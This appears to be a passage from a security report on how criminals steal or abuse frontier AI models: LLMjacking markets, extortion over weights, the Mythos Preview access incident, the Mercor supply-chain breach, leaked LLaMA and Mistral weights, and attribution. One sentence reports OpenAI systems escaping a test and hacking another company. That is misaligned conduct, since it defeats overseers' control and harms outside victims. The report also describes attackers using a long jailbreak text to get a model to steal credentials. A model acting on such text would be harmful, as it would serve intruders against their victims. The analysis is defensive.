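The group would still have to find machines. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster in spring 2026 to trying to buy drugs. But two servers are a small order, and criminals are used to paying through intermediaries. If the group feared that a host would discover the model, it could buy its own machines, but this would cost much more. Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium* lists a server with eight 141 GB H20s, a slower Nvidia chip, at 3.25 million yuan. Two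 would cost more than $900,000 at the same exchange rate, nearly all of an OC3 budget.

The cost of the engineering is harder to estimate. Open models come with software and instructions for running them, but a thief with a closed model may have to steal or reconstruct the developer's code, then get the model working across two servers. Some ransomware groups have few people to spare for this. A leak from one such group, The Gentlemen, exposed nine internal accounts, and Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) found that one person ran the infrastructure, built the ransomware and managed the payouts. The group could hire an engineer, but would then have to trust somebody new with a very valuable secret.

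For a well-funded group, the theft itself is probably still the main barrier, because renting two servers is easy by comparison. The group first has to reach the part of the network where the weights are, then copy them out, which the developer can make harder by limiting outgoing data. Copying that much data may be possible, since in 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken 1 TB from Nvidia, about as much as the weights in this example, during a week inside its systems.

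A group that succeeded might not make much from its affiliates. The machines cost $1,340 a day, or about $40,000 a month, so a group that takes 10 per cent of each ransom would need about $400,000 in extra ransoms every month to break even. One ransom of about $500,000, which hackers demanded from an Israeli company, would be enough if it were paid in full. If victims usually pay the $60,000 to $80,000 that the company mentioned in its reply, the group would need five to seven extra payments a month.

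### Why stolen access suits most criminals better

A thief who steals access needs no accelerators or engineers, and the account's owner pays for every request. The thief can start at once and move to another account if one is lost. Sysdig says it coined the term LLMjacking for this kind of theft in May 2024, when thieves mostly wanted free use of a model. They later began to sell access, and by June 2026 Sysdig had found someone using an exposed model to power an automated attack tool. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Crystal Morin of Sysdig describes this as a change from doing college homework to building offensive tools in about 24 months.

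Reselling stolen access to AI models is already an organised business. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the security firm Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions against decoy AI services, an average of 972 a day. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes an operation in which one part searched for exposed services, another tested them, and an online marketplace sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60 per cent below list price. The marketplace accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency, as Sysdig also notes. At those discounts, use worth $1,000 at list price brings the seller $400 to $600, while the account's owner is billed the full $1,000.

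The Swedish security firm Truesec attributes demand for stolen access to rising prices and to American efforts to keep the latest models from users in some countries, including China. It estimates that the theft can cost a victim more than $100,000 a day. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a case from May 2026 in which an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests through a company's cloud account in two minutes, before the service slowed them down. CrowdStrike, the security firm that reported the case, thought many of the requests came from the intruder's own customers.

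Sellers find the access they sell mostly through automated searches. In one search, somebody sent exposed models about 27,000 queries asking how many states the United States has. An answer shows that a model is there and helps distinguish it from other models. Bob Rudis of the security firm GreyNoise, quoted in IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026), thinks a list of available models would be valuable to brokers who sell access.

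Other thieves collect keys. Cimpanu (2026), in *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs*, describes an attacker who took more than 50,000 keys and other secrets from over 400 organisations and looked for AI credentials among them. The logs that revealed the thefts covered only ten days. Amazon also caught AI agents collecting keys in October and November 2026, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*. The agents mainly targeted gateways, which can store a company's keys for several AI providers at once. Amazon could not verify all the successes the agents recorded. If a partner in a restricted-access programme kept its key in such a gateway, a thief could take that key without looking for an unreleased model.

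The most detailed account of criminals using stolen access is Symantec's report of 21 October 2026 on its honeypot, the decoy AI service that logged more than 127,000 outside requests. The operators of one attack tool sent the decoy their complete instructions, expecting a real model to follow them. The decoy recorded the instructions but did not run the attackers' tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026).

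The operators wanted the model to break in, steal credentials, copy databases and install software that mines the cryptocurrency Monero. They gave it about 74 tools and a long text meant to overcome its safeguards, partly by presenting credential theft as normal programming work. They also wanted more keys and exposed models, so that each break-in could help them carry out the next.

The study is good evidence of what these operators intended, but it doesn't show how much they earned. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec gave neither the number of attackers behind the requests nor the number of victims. Many of the requests were only scans, so counting them doesn't show how many crimes took place. The operators were willing to use whichever model answered, which suggests they cared more about free computing power than about having the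 best model.

Users of another decoy had even more ordinary needs. A researcher disguised a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, as a powerful AI server, and it received more than 113,000 requests in a month. About 23 per cent were attempts to discover or exploit AI services, according to Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them*. AppSec Adventures' *LLMjacking* (2026) reports that people tried to use the server to analyse technical documents, write erotic novels, process social media data and pass requests on to Anthropic's models. An unreleased model would add little to any of these uses.

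Stolen access to an unreleased model would be awkward to resell. Few people have accounts with this access and the developer knows who they are, so a burst of requests from strangers would stand out. The seller would also have to advertise something that could only have been stolen from a few companies. A criminal who used the account alone and sparingly might keep it longer. Morin thinks intruders who don't automate very heavy use can go unnoticed. They would still face the model's safeguards, unless the account belonged to a tester who could use a version without them.

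### Selling the weights

The weights of a frontier model have no known market price. Training costs don't provide one, because they reflect what the developer spent, not what a criminal could get for a copy. A buyer would consider how much the model could earn before equally good ones became available, what it would cost to run, and the risk of getting caught. The discounted prices charged for stolen access are little help in estimating what weights would sell for, since those customers pay per request and don't need servers to run the model.

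Stolen weights would probably have few buyers. A criminal reseller would need the hardware described above and enough customers to keep it in use. A rival developer could easily run the model, but would put its lawful business at risk. After the 2022 theft from Nvidia, SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked* argued that Western competitors would refuse to use the stolen designs, while Chinese chip companies could use them to catch up. That prediction was about chips, but the same legal risk would deter many buyers of weights. A government might also buy the weights, and the thieves might then no longer count as purely criminal.

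Both sides would also have trouble trusting each other. A careful buyer would want to test the model before paying, so the seller might have to run it first. After the sale, either side could sell more copies, and each copy would make the next one worth less. Some stolen files may not be usable. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Employee Data Leaked, Hackers Threaten Trade Secrets* suggested in 2022 that Nvidia's design files were probably encrypted and might have little value outside its network. Even a buyer with a working model might have to keep it private, because the developer could recognise it by its answers.

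A group that steals weights on commission avoids some of these problems because it has a buyer from the start. Selling the weights looks like the least practical of the five options for a gang without a buyer.

### Extorting the developer

An extortion group can make money without running the model or finding a buyer if the developer believes that the group has the weights and fears what it will do with them. The developer of an unreleased model has many reasons for fear, including the loss of its lead over competitors and harm done with a model it had decided not to release. If it pays, it has only the group's promise to delete the weights, because it can't check that every copy is gone.

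The Lapsus$ case shows how unreliable such a promise may be. The group demanded that Nvidia remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards, and threatened to publish hardware files if it refused. Lapsus$ was also selling a tool to bypass that limit, according to HotHardware's *Hackers Threaten NVIDIA With 1TB Data Leak*. Sophos, a security company, noted that the market for the tool would disappear if Nvidia gave in. Lapsus$ then added a demand that Nvidia make its drivers open source, and leaked source code and employees' credentials.

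In late 2026 two ransomware groups made new claims against Nvidia. On 18 November The Gentlemen added the company to its leak site, where it threatens to publish victims' data. The listing had a countdown of about ten days but did not describe what the group claimed to have taken. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Faces Hack Claim From the Gentlemen Ransomware Gang* (2026) found no stolen files or technical evidence on the page. Infobae, citing The Register, reported that the deadline passed on 28 November, apparently without a payment, and that the group then published more samples.

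Inc Ransom made its claim on 3 December and gave Nvidia 21 days to respond. It also published phone numbers that it said belonged to executives, and complained that most of the people it called had shown little interest.

| | The Gentlemen, November 2026 | Inc Ransom, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the group claims | It stole Nvidia data, including documents on the Vera Rubin chip platform | It stole about 650 GB dating from 2019 to 2026, including firmware, roadmaps and Vera Rubin prototypes, in a new intrusion |
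| What it has published | Screenshots and later samples | 25 screenshots |
| What Nvidia has confirmed | It is investigating a possible incident at a third-party partner | Nothing |
| What Nvidia has denied | It found no indication that its own systems or networks were affected | Nothing specific to this claim |
| What remains unknown | Whether the documents are genuine and where they came from | Whether these are new files or The Gentlemen's files again |

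TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach* (2026) puts Nvidia's "no indication" finding beside Inc Ransom's claim in its summary, but Nvidia was responding to The Gentlemen in November. The finding also covers only Nvidia's own systems, so if a partner lost the files, Nvidia's statement and the group's claim to have Nvidia documents could both be true.

The screenshots fit that explanation, though they don't prove it. A Cybernews researcher saw lists of parts, manufacturing information and what looked like data-centre layouts, with references to Ingrasys, a supplier to Nvidia (*Nvidia hit by hackers*). Some pages had "NVIDIA Confidential" watermarks, but a supplier's copies could have those too. In October, The Gentlemen had listed another supplier, Jentech, on its site and claimed to have stolen more than 9 TB of data. Nobody has confirmed that theft or shown that Jentech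 is the partner Nvidia is investigating.

The Gentlemen's record is another reason for caution. Realtid's *Hackare hotar Nvidia med dataläcka* reports that Ransomnews, which tracks these groups, had verified only 95 of the more than 1,100 victims listed on the group's site. Researchers say the group has exaggerated attacks, named the wrong victims and reused stolen data. Unverified attacks may still have happened, because companies often don't disclose them. The site may also leave out many real attacks. TechRadar's *Nvidia confirms it is investigating possible third-party data breach* (2026) notes that Check Point found records of more than 1,570 victims on one affiliate's server.

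Extortion groups routinely exaggerate their claims. Dominic Alvieri, a security researcher, said he would not call Inc Ransom's claim a national security threat, but that the group had to present it that way to try to get paid. A group that claimed to have an unreleased AI model could also call it a national security threat, and reporters would find the claim hard to ignore.

An AI developer could test a group's claim to have stolen its weights by asking for part of the file and comparing the numbers with its own checkpoints. A match would prove that the group had obtained that part, but not the rest. Outsiders couldn't make the comparison without the original weights, so they would have to rely on the developer, which might not want to admit the theft. Screenshots of conversations with an unreleased model would be weaker evidence, because a criminal could fake them and genuine ones would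 show only that somebody had used the model.

### Publishing for reputation

Some thieves may want recognition more than money. When Lapsus$ demanded open-source drivers from Nvidia, some members of its Telegram chat cheered and others mocked the demand as unrealistic. A hobbyist who stole a famous model and published it under a pseudonym would get attention, and would need little skill beyond what the theft required.

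Fame could also bring a ransomware group some income. If the group depends on affiliates, a well-known victim helps it recruit them, even if the victim never pays. But once a group has published the weights, it has nothing left to sell or to threaten the developer with, and other criminals can run the model too. The group would also become a priority for police in several countries.

Publication is more likely to follow a failed extortion attempt. A group that never carries out its threats will struggle to frighten its next victim, and The Gentlemen released more samples after Nvidia's deadline passed. A developer that refuses to pay for stolen weights therefore has to prepare for their publication, even if the thieves had no interest in fame.

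## What has been taken so far?

No publicly known case matches the worst outcome above, in which criminals hold an unreleased model's weights and threaten to publish them. Hobbyists have gained access to an unreleased frontier model, criminals have stolen data from a company that helps train such models, and developers have accidentally exposed some of their own secrets. Weights have also leaked, but the best-known leaks started with people the developer had allowed to hold a copy.

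### How a Discord group got into Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made the Mythos Preview incident public on 21 April, citing documents and one anonymous source. An extract on Slashdot links this source to a private Discord chat channel where members look for information about unreleased AI models. Their bots search sites such as GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for details that Anthropic and other developers have left exposed.

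To use Mythos Preview, the group needed permission to use Anthropic's systems and the model's location on them. Bloomberg's source already had permission through contract work for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group guessed the location from the format Anthropic had used for its other models. Hackers had recently revealed details of that format by stealing data from Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI developers.

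The group got in on 7 April, according to Tech Brew (2026). That was the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and gave its chosen partners access to the model. VKTR adds that the group had tried several other approaches before this one worked.

A server can check whether each user has permission for a particular model, so guessing a restricted model's address shouldn't be enough to use it. Either the vendor's environment had no such check for Mythos Preview, or the check accepted the permission that the contractor already had for other work. Anthropic does not appear to have said which.

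The incident is also hard to place on RAND's scale of attackers, because the group's budget and methods look like OC1 but its insider belongs at OC3. The insider's help was more useful to these few hobbyists than any hacking skill.

Some articles simplify the story. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* emphasises the guessed address, while Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a worker who opened the model to colleagues. In Bloomberg's account, the access depended on both the worker and the guess, and the people who shared it were members of the Discord channel.

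The group's access came from a vendor that Anthropic used for its own work, and none of the reports suggests that it came through a Glasswing partner. The Next Web counts 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and around 40 further organisations. David Lindner, the security chief who spoke to Fortune, thought a leak was nearly inevitable with so many people at these companies able to use the model. He may have been right about the risk, but a shorter list of partners would not have kept this group out.

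The group used the model regularly for two weeks after gaining access. Its members asked for things like simple websites and avoided anything related to cybersecurity so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. Citing Bloomberg, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote two days after its report that the group still had access.

### What Anthropic confirmed, and what it didn't

Anthropic told CBS News that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its third-party vendor environments. It had found no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). Anthropic did not confirm in this statement that the group had used Mythos Preview.

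The best evidence that outsiders used the model is what they showed Bloomberg. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that screenshots and a live demonstration backed up the source's account. A live demonstration is much harder to fake than screenshots. Together with Anthropic's statement about a vendor, it makes it quite likely that outsiders did use the model.

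The source is the only evidence for other parts of the story, including the role of Mercor's data and the claims that the group meant no harm and chose harmless tasks. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* points out how much of the reassurance depends on taking the group at its word. A demonstration on one day can't show what people did with the model on the previous thirteen days.

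The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. If so, the incident was considerably worse than the headlines suggested, because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview but might not have announced the others. The claim is plausible because someone who evaluates models for a living may well have permission to use several, and a guess about how Anthropic names one model could work for the next. But a member of a group that collects unreleased models has a reason to exaggerate, and none of the coverage describes any evidence for the claim.

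Anthropic could settle most of these points from its logs, but it seems not to have published the outcome of its investigation. Jungco, in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, described the investigation as ongoing and the full extent of the access as unclear, and quoted a newspaper that could not identify the vendor. We also don't know whether or when Anthropic cut off the group's access. It presumably did so soon after Bloomberg called, since withdrawing one contractor's permission is easy, but this is a guess.

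### A serious failure or a minor misuse?

Hart (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating*, argues that this was a serious failure. The theft from Mercor was public knowledge before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the company had reason to expect that someone would use the stolen details. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, told Hart that the failure was "entirely imaginable" and that the industry had dealt with others like it for 20 years. He also said that Anthropic can log and track the use of its models. With so few authorised users, the company should have had a good chance of spotting unauthorised ones, yet it was a reporter who uncovered the access.

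Hart also quotes Pia Hüsch of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, who called the episode a humiliation for Anthropic. She was more worried about who might come next. If a few people without sophisticated means could do this, so could many others, some with a lot of money and less restraint.

On a milder reading, the group took up a challenge and used the model for fun. It did not get a copy of the weights, Anthropic could end its access, and there are no known victims. Hüsch herself said that no company is ever completely secure, and Hart notes that Mercor, not Anthropic, lost the details that made the guess possible. Tim Mackey of the software security firm Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing had been "effectively a challenge", much like a capture-the-flag exercise.

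Both readings can be right. The damage was probably small, though the evidence for this comes mostly from the people who would have caused it. But the failure to notice them was serious, because they had access to the model for 14 days before Bloomberg's report, and attackers can now write an exploit within hours of a flaw's discovery. A criminal with the same access would have had time to find a flaw, write an exploit and use it before anyone at Anthropic knew there was a problem.

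However, that criminal would have had to ask the model for help with hacking, which this group took care not to do. Anthropic may watch more closely for dangerous requests than for unfamiliar users asking for websites. The incident shows that an intruder who makes only harmless requests can go unnoticed for two weeks, but it provides little evidence of how long someone asking for help with hacking could do so.

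Lindner told Fortune that if a random Discord group had got in, China must have done so already. It is reasonable to think that foreign intelligence services tried. But the group got in partly because one of its members happened to have the right contract, so its success is weak evidence that anyone else succeeded.

### How thieves reached the laboratories' supplier

Mercor recruits experts in fields from medicine to literature to produce data that improves AI models. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. Such a company has to know something about what each customer wants its models to learn. One break-in could therefore expose the plans of several competing laboratories without the thieves entering any laboratory's own network.

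The attack on Mercor came through a supplier, which had probably been attacked through another supplier. SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* traces the route. In March 2026 attackers tampered with Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM is a free software library that connects applications to AI services. Its developers used Trivy to check their code and believe the attackers reached them through it. A hacking group called TeamPCP then used a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials to publish two malicious versions of the library, and Mercor was one of the companies affected.

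The poisoned versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but programmers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day. At one million downloads a day, there would be about 28,000 in 40 minutes. Some of those would have been older, clean versions, but the total is still large enough to explain why Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. The malicious code was meant to collect credentials, which TeamPCP or its associates could use later against whichever victims looked most profitable.

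Lapsus$, which had stolen Nvidia's files four years earlier, then claimed to have about 4 TB of Mercor's data. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks online attacks, the group said this included 939 GB of source code. Samples on its leak site appeared to contain internal messages, support tickets and two videos of Mercor's AI systems talking to contractors.

How Lapsus$ got the data is less certain. Tom's Hardware says the group used the LiteLLM compromise and chose Mercor deliberately. Nolan writes only that researchers at the security firm Wiz believe TeamPCP has begun to work with Lapsus$ and other extortion groups. If the researchers are right, one group collects credentials in bulk and another picks the victims worth blackmailing. Mercor, as a supplier to three of the largest AI developers, would be an obvious choice even for criminals with no interest in AI.

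Mercor confirmed much less than Lapsus$ claimed. It said the LiteLLM attack had affected it, that it had contained the incident and that outside investigators were working on it. It did not answer Fortune's questions about Lapsus$. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* notes that Mercor had not validated the 4 TB figure or the full extent of the exposed data.

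Mercor's customers still took the risk seriously. Meta paused its work with the company indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects but began investigating whether the thieves had seen its training data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also investigating, and that the laboratories' training methods, which would count as algorithmic insights, may have been exposed. But a customer would investigate whether or not anything had been taken, so the investigations show only that the laboratories thought a loss was possible.

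Mercor's contractors may have lost the most. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) counts at least seven class actions over the exposure of their data, including biometrics and screenshots of their computers. The entry is an AI-generated summary of allegations, not of court findings. The biometrics would interest fraudsters. If the screenshots are real, some may show tasks that a laboratory had set, which could interest its rivals.

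The only known use of Mercor's data against a laboratory is the guess that led the Discord group to Mythos Preview. Press reports of the Lapsus$ claim appeared on 31 March, and the group was using the model seven days later. It took a naming format from the stolen data, which was worth almost nothing by itself and which nobody at Mercor would have thought to guard like a trade secret. The successful guess also suggests that the data contained genuine information about Anthropic's systems, though the evidence again comes from Bloomberg's source.

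### Secrets that Anthropic gave away by accident

In late March, Anthropic itself exposed the existence of Mythos Preview, about two weeks before it meant to announce the model. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributes this to human error and a misconfigured content management system, the software that stores a website's published and unpublished pages. A draft blog post in that system called the model "a step change" in performance. Fortune reporters found the details in a database that anyone could open.

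No one stole anything in this case, and the leak did not include the model, but it told everyone who follows such news that Anthropic had something worth finding. The two weeks' notice may have helped people who were already searching for unreleased models. They got in on the day of the announcement, which would have been easier if they knew what to look for, though Bloomberg's source did not mention the blog post.

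Anthropic made a second mistake at the end of March, when it released a version of Claude Code, its coding tool, with a file from which anyone could recover the tool's source code. Copies spread quickly. The company blamed a packaging error and said the file exposed no customer data or credentials. Claude Code runs on the user's computer and sends requests to a model on Anthropic's servers, so its source code does not contain the model's weights. Rivals can learn from the code how Anthropic gets useful work out of a model, and such code sometimes contains the names of unreleased features. No public evidence connects this leak to the Discord group.

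Neither mistake required an attacker, so both are hard to classify as thefts. But the group's bots were looking for this kind of carelessness. A hobbyist who spends long enough collecting what several companies expose through small mistakes may end up with as much useful information as someone who breaks in.

### Weights that authorised users passed on

Weights have also reached people the developer had not approved. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and let researchers apply for a copy of the weights. About a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets many people download from each other without a central server. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process. It asked websites to remove copies but could not get them all taken down.

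The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they took up about 130 GB, an eighth of the size of the current model in the earlier example (1,050 GB). People could download it at home, and within weeks programmers had the smaller versions running on laptops. A leaked current frontier model would spread more slowly, and most people who downloaded it would lack the hardware to run it, though commercial hosts would not.

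It is hard to say how much damage the LLaMA leak did. Less than five months later, Meta published the weights of its next model, Llama 2, for anyone to download, so the leak mostly brought forward something Meta was about to do anyway. The same would not be true of a leaked model that its developer had withheld because it was dangerous.

In January 2024, a model from the French developer Mistral also leaked. It appeared online under the name "miqu", and users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model. He did not treat the leak as a disaster, and the company later released better models.

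Neither case is weight theft in the strict sense, because nobody had to break into the developer's or a host's systems. The leaker apparently already had the files, or got them from someone who did. Both cases are still a warning about on-premises deployment, because the developer's own security could not protect copies held by a few hundred LLaMA researchers or by a customer's enthusiastic employee.

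### Why the lack of a confirmed weight theft proves little

The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. This does not rule out thefts that went undetected or undisclosed. The prominent cases before and after that date were not weight thefts. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took trade secrets about AI hardware and software. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own systems escaped from a test in July 2026 and hacked another AI company.

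A theft becomes public only if someone notices it and someone then discloses it. A developer that misses the copying will probably not discover it later, and one that does notice may keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors or encouraging imitators. A 2023 intrusion at OpenAI became public only the following year, when a newspaper reported it. The Mythos Preview incident became public because someone in the group talked to a reporter.

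Some thieves want publicity. An extortion group that had a frontier model's weights would usually threaten the developer in public if private threats failed, and a hobbyist looking for fame would post the weights online. The LLaMA and miqu leaks became known because someone put the files online. An intelligence service, a rival's spy or an insider who wants to start a company would try hard to keep the theft secret.

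A simple calculation shows how differently the same silence bears on these thieves. Suppose someone thought at the outset that there was a 20 per cent chance that an extortion group had stolen a frontier model's weights, and the same chance that a quiet thief had. Suppose also that the public would hear about 90 per cent of thefts by extortionists and 10 per cent of thefts by quiet thieves. These numbers are invented for illustration. Hearing nothing should then reduce the estimate for extortionists to

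(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4 per cent,

but the estimate for quiet thieves only to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) = 18.4 per cent.

The lack of a public case is therefore fairly good evidence that no extortion group has stolen a frontier model's weights and not been paid. It is weaker evidence that no developer has paid such a group immediately, since the group would then have no reason to announce the theft. It is very little evidence that no one has stolen weights and kept the theft secret.

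The absence of reported thefts is stronger evidence that old models were not stolen than that new ones were not. A theft can take several years to come out, as employees leave and talk, prosecutors bring charges, or products appear that resemble the stolen model too closely. Last summer's models are the ones a thief would want, but a theft from then may not have had time to come out, as a theft of weights from 2023 has.

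Extortion groups may have produced no stolen frontier weights because hardly any of them have tried, rather than because security is good. The Mercor case suggests that they can make money from an AI company's suppliers with the methods they use on other targets, without having to learn where a laboratory keeps its checkpoints. More of them might try if they came to believe that a developer would pay a great deal to get its weights back.

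| Date | What was taken or exposed | By whom | General route | How well confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Weights of Meta's LLaMA models | An unknown person, posting on 4chan | Copies that Meta had given to approved researchers | Well: the files were public, and Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process |
| January 2024 | Compressed weights of an older Mistral model | An employee of a customer with early access | The customer's own copy | Well: Mistral's chief executive confirmed it |
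| Late March 2026 | Draft announcement of Claude Mythos Preview | Nobody; reporters found it | A misconfigured content system at Anthropic | Well |
| End of March 2026 | Source code of Claude Code, without any weights | Nobody; members of the public copied it | A packaging error at Anthropic | Well: Anthropic confirmed it |
| Late March 2026 | Mercor's data, possibly including laboratories' training methods | Lapsus$ claims the theft; TeamPCP carried out the attack on LiteLLM | Malicious code in a software library that Mercor used | Partly: Mercor confirmed the attack, but not the amount, the contents or Lapsus$'s role |
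| From 7 April 2026 | Use of Claude Mythos Preview, without its weights | A private Discord group | A contractor's permission and a guess based on Mercor's data | Fairly well for the access, which Bloomberg saw demonstrated; only by Bloomberg's source for the group's harmless use |
| Unknown, by April 2026 | Use of other unreleased Anthropic models | The same Discord group | Presumably the same | Poorly: only Bloomberg's source claims it |

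## How do investigators tell a criminal group from a state-linked one?

A developer that discovers a theft has to respond before it knows who the thief is. An extortion group will probably demand a ransom, while a foreign intelligence service will probably stay silent, and its involvement calls for counterintelligence officers as well as the police. Attribution means judging, with a stated degree of confidence, who carried out an intrusion and for whom. Investigators can often link several intrusions to the same people long before they can say whom those people worked for.

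In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), the best-known scholarly account, Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree and depends on the investigators' skill, time and money, and on the attackers' mistakes. They divide the work into three levels. At the tactical level, technical staff establish how the intruders got in and what they did. At the operational level, analysts add non-technical information, such as who would want the stolen data, to work out what kind of operation it was. At the strategic level, senior officials judge who was responsible and why, and decide how to respond. An AI company's security team can do much of the tactical work, but it can't intercept a suspect's messages or arrest anybody, so it is badly placed to say whom the intruders served.

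### From traces to a name

Investigators start with the evidence intruders leave behind, including their malware, the servers they used to control it, and logs that reveal working habits such as their hours and the language they type in. Investigators also look at which organisations the intruders chose, which files they copied and what happened afterwards. At an AI company, someone who copied one checkpoint and left would look different from someone who also read months of research notes.

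A single trace is rarely strong evidence of who is behind an intrusion, so investigators look for several that point the same way. VPN Central's *China-linked hackers quietly targeted Southeast Asian military systems for years, researchers say* describes a campaign studied by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The intruders worked at hours that fitted the UTC+8 time zone, used some cloud services based in China and left Simplified Chinese text in parts of their control system. Singapore and Western Australia also use UTC+8, anyone can rent a Chinese server, and a careful impostor could add the text. All three traces together are harder to explain away, especially when the targets are military. Unit 42 concluded with moderate confidence that the group operated from China, but did not name a particular group or agency.

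Analysts then put intrusions with similar traces into a cluster, a set of activity they think one group carried out. Firms give each cluster a provisional label. Google's labels begin with UNC, for uncategorised, and Unit 42 puts STA in a label when it suspects a state. Each firm sees different victims, so one group may end up with several names. The FBI (2026) lists Luna Moth, Chatty Spider and UNC3753 as other names for a criminal gang, the Silent Ransom Group.

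Deciding which intrusions belong in a cluster takes judgement. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on how people abused its Claude models, treats several criminals as suspected affiliates of one extortion collective, ShinyHunters. They used their own tools and seemed to work separately, but Anthropic thought their methods and aims were similar enough to make them part of one operation. This inference is reasonable, though criminals also copy each other. If analysts put an intrusion in the wrong cluster, they will blame the wrong people for it, even if their evidence about the rest of the cluster is good.

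Investigators often depend on an attacker's carelessness to connect a cluster of activity with people. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, known as frkoo, exposed the address of an attack server and the access tokens of several Telegram bots. Anthropic traced another group of hackers to Changsha, in China's Hunan province, and identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in the province. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive operations. Anthropic calls their campaign espionage, and some of the material they collected matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, but Anthropic does not say that any agency employed them.

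Investigators may identify the company behind a hacking group without learning whether it works for a state. F5's *QTFY Threat Group Exploits Log4Shell, Ivanti, and BeyondTrust Vulnerabilities* reports that in August 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force tied QTFY, a China-linked group, to a firm called Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. The FBI (2026) says the agencies drew on incident response and other investigative work. A firm like this could be working for a government, another client or itself, and investigators usually can't tell which from malware on a victim's network. To find out, they need contracts, payments, intercepted messages or a witness.

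Governments can get such evidence much more easily than security firms can, but the firms see more of the victims' networks. The FBI's cyber strategy of September 2026 therefore describes attribution as strongest when investigators combine the bureau's evidence with intelligence from other US agencies and foreign partners, data from private companies, and reports from victims.

Finally, investigators say how confident they are in the attribution. In American intelligence usage, high confidence generally means the judgement rests on good information from several sources. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. These grades describe the quality of the evidence and don't translate into percentages.

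A confidence grade also applies only to the exact claim it accompanies. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organisations. In the Southeast Asian case, Unit 42 had moderate confidence in a weaker claim, that the group operated from China. Companies rarely publish all their evidence, so outsiders have to take much of the grading on trust.

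*Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which hackers wrote to AI policy experts under the names of real people, including a senior Anthropic employee and a former White House technology official. The hackers asked the experts to comment on the military use of Claude or invited them to join a nonexistent policy panel. In later messages, they sent malware or tried to obtain passwords.

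The security firm Proofpoint linked a hacking group it calls TA419 to China through the group's malware, servers and targets. The hackers approached fewer than ten people, who worked on subjects like AI regulation and export controls. Proofpoint inferred that the hackers wanted to learn how the US makes policy rather than steal technology. A criminal would struggle to sell a policy analyst's emails, and a thief who wanted model weights would have had more reason to write to engineers. The targets are therefore good evidence of what the hackers wanted and somewhat weaker evidence of who employed them.

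### How the two kinds of group differ

Criminals have to turn a theft into money, usually soon. An intelligence service wants information, or access it can use later, and generally does better if the victim never finds out. Most of the differences investigators look for follow from these aims.

| Evidence | Financially motivated group | State-linked group | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often takes data within hours of getting in | May stay in a network for months or years | AI agents can speed up either group |
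| Noise | Can accept alarms if it finishes before anyone responds | Usually tries to stay hidden | State-linked groups also use noisy public tools |
| Patience | Usually looks for an easier victim | Often returns to a target or approaches it through somebody else | A large enough ransom can pay for months of work |
| Demands for money | Common | Rare | A state can fake a demand, and some states steal money |
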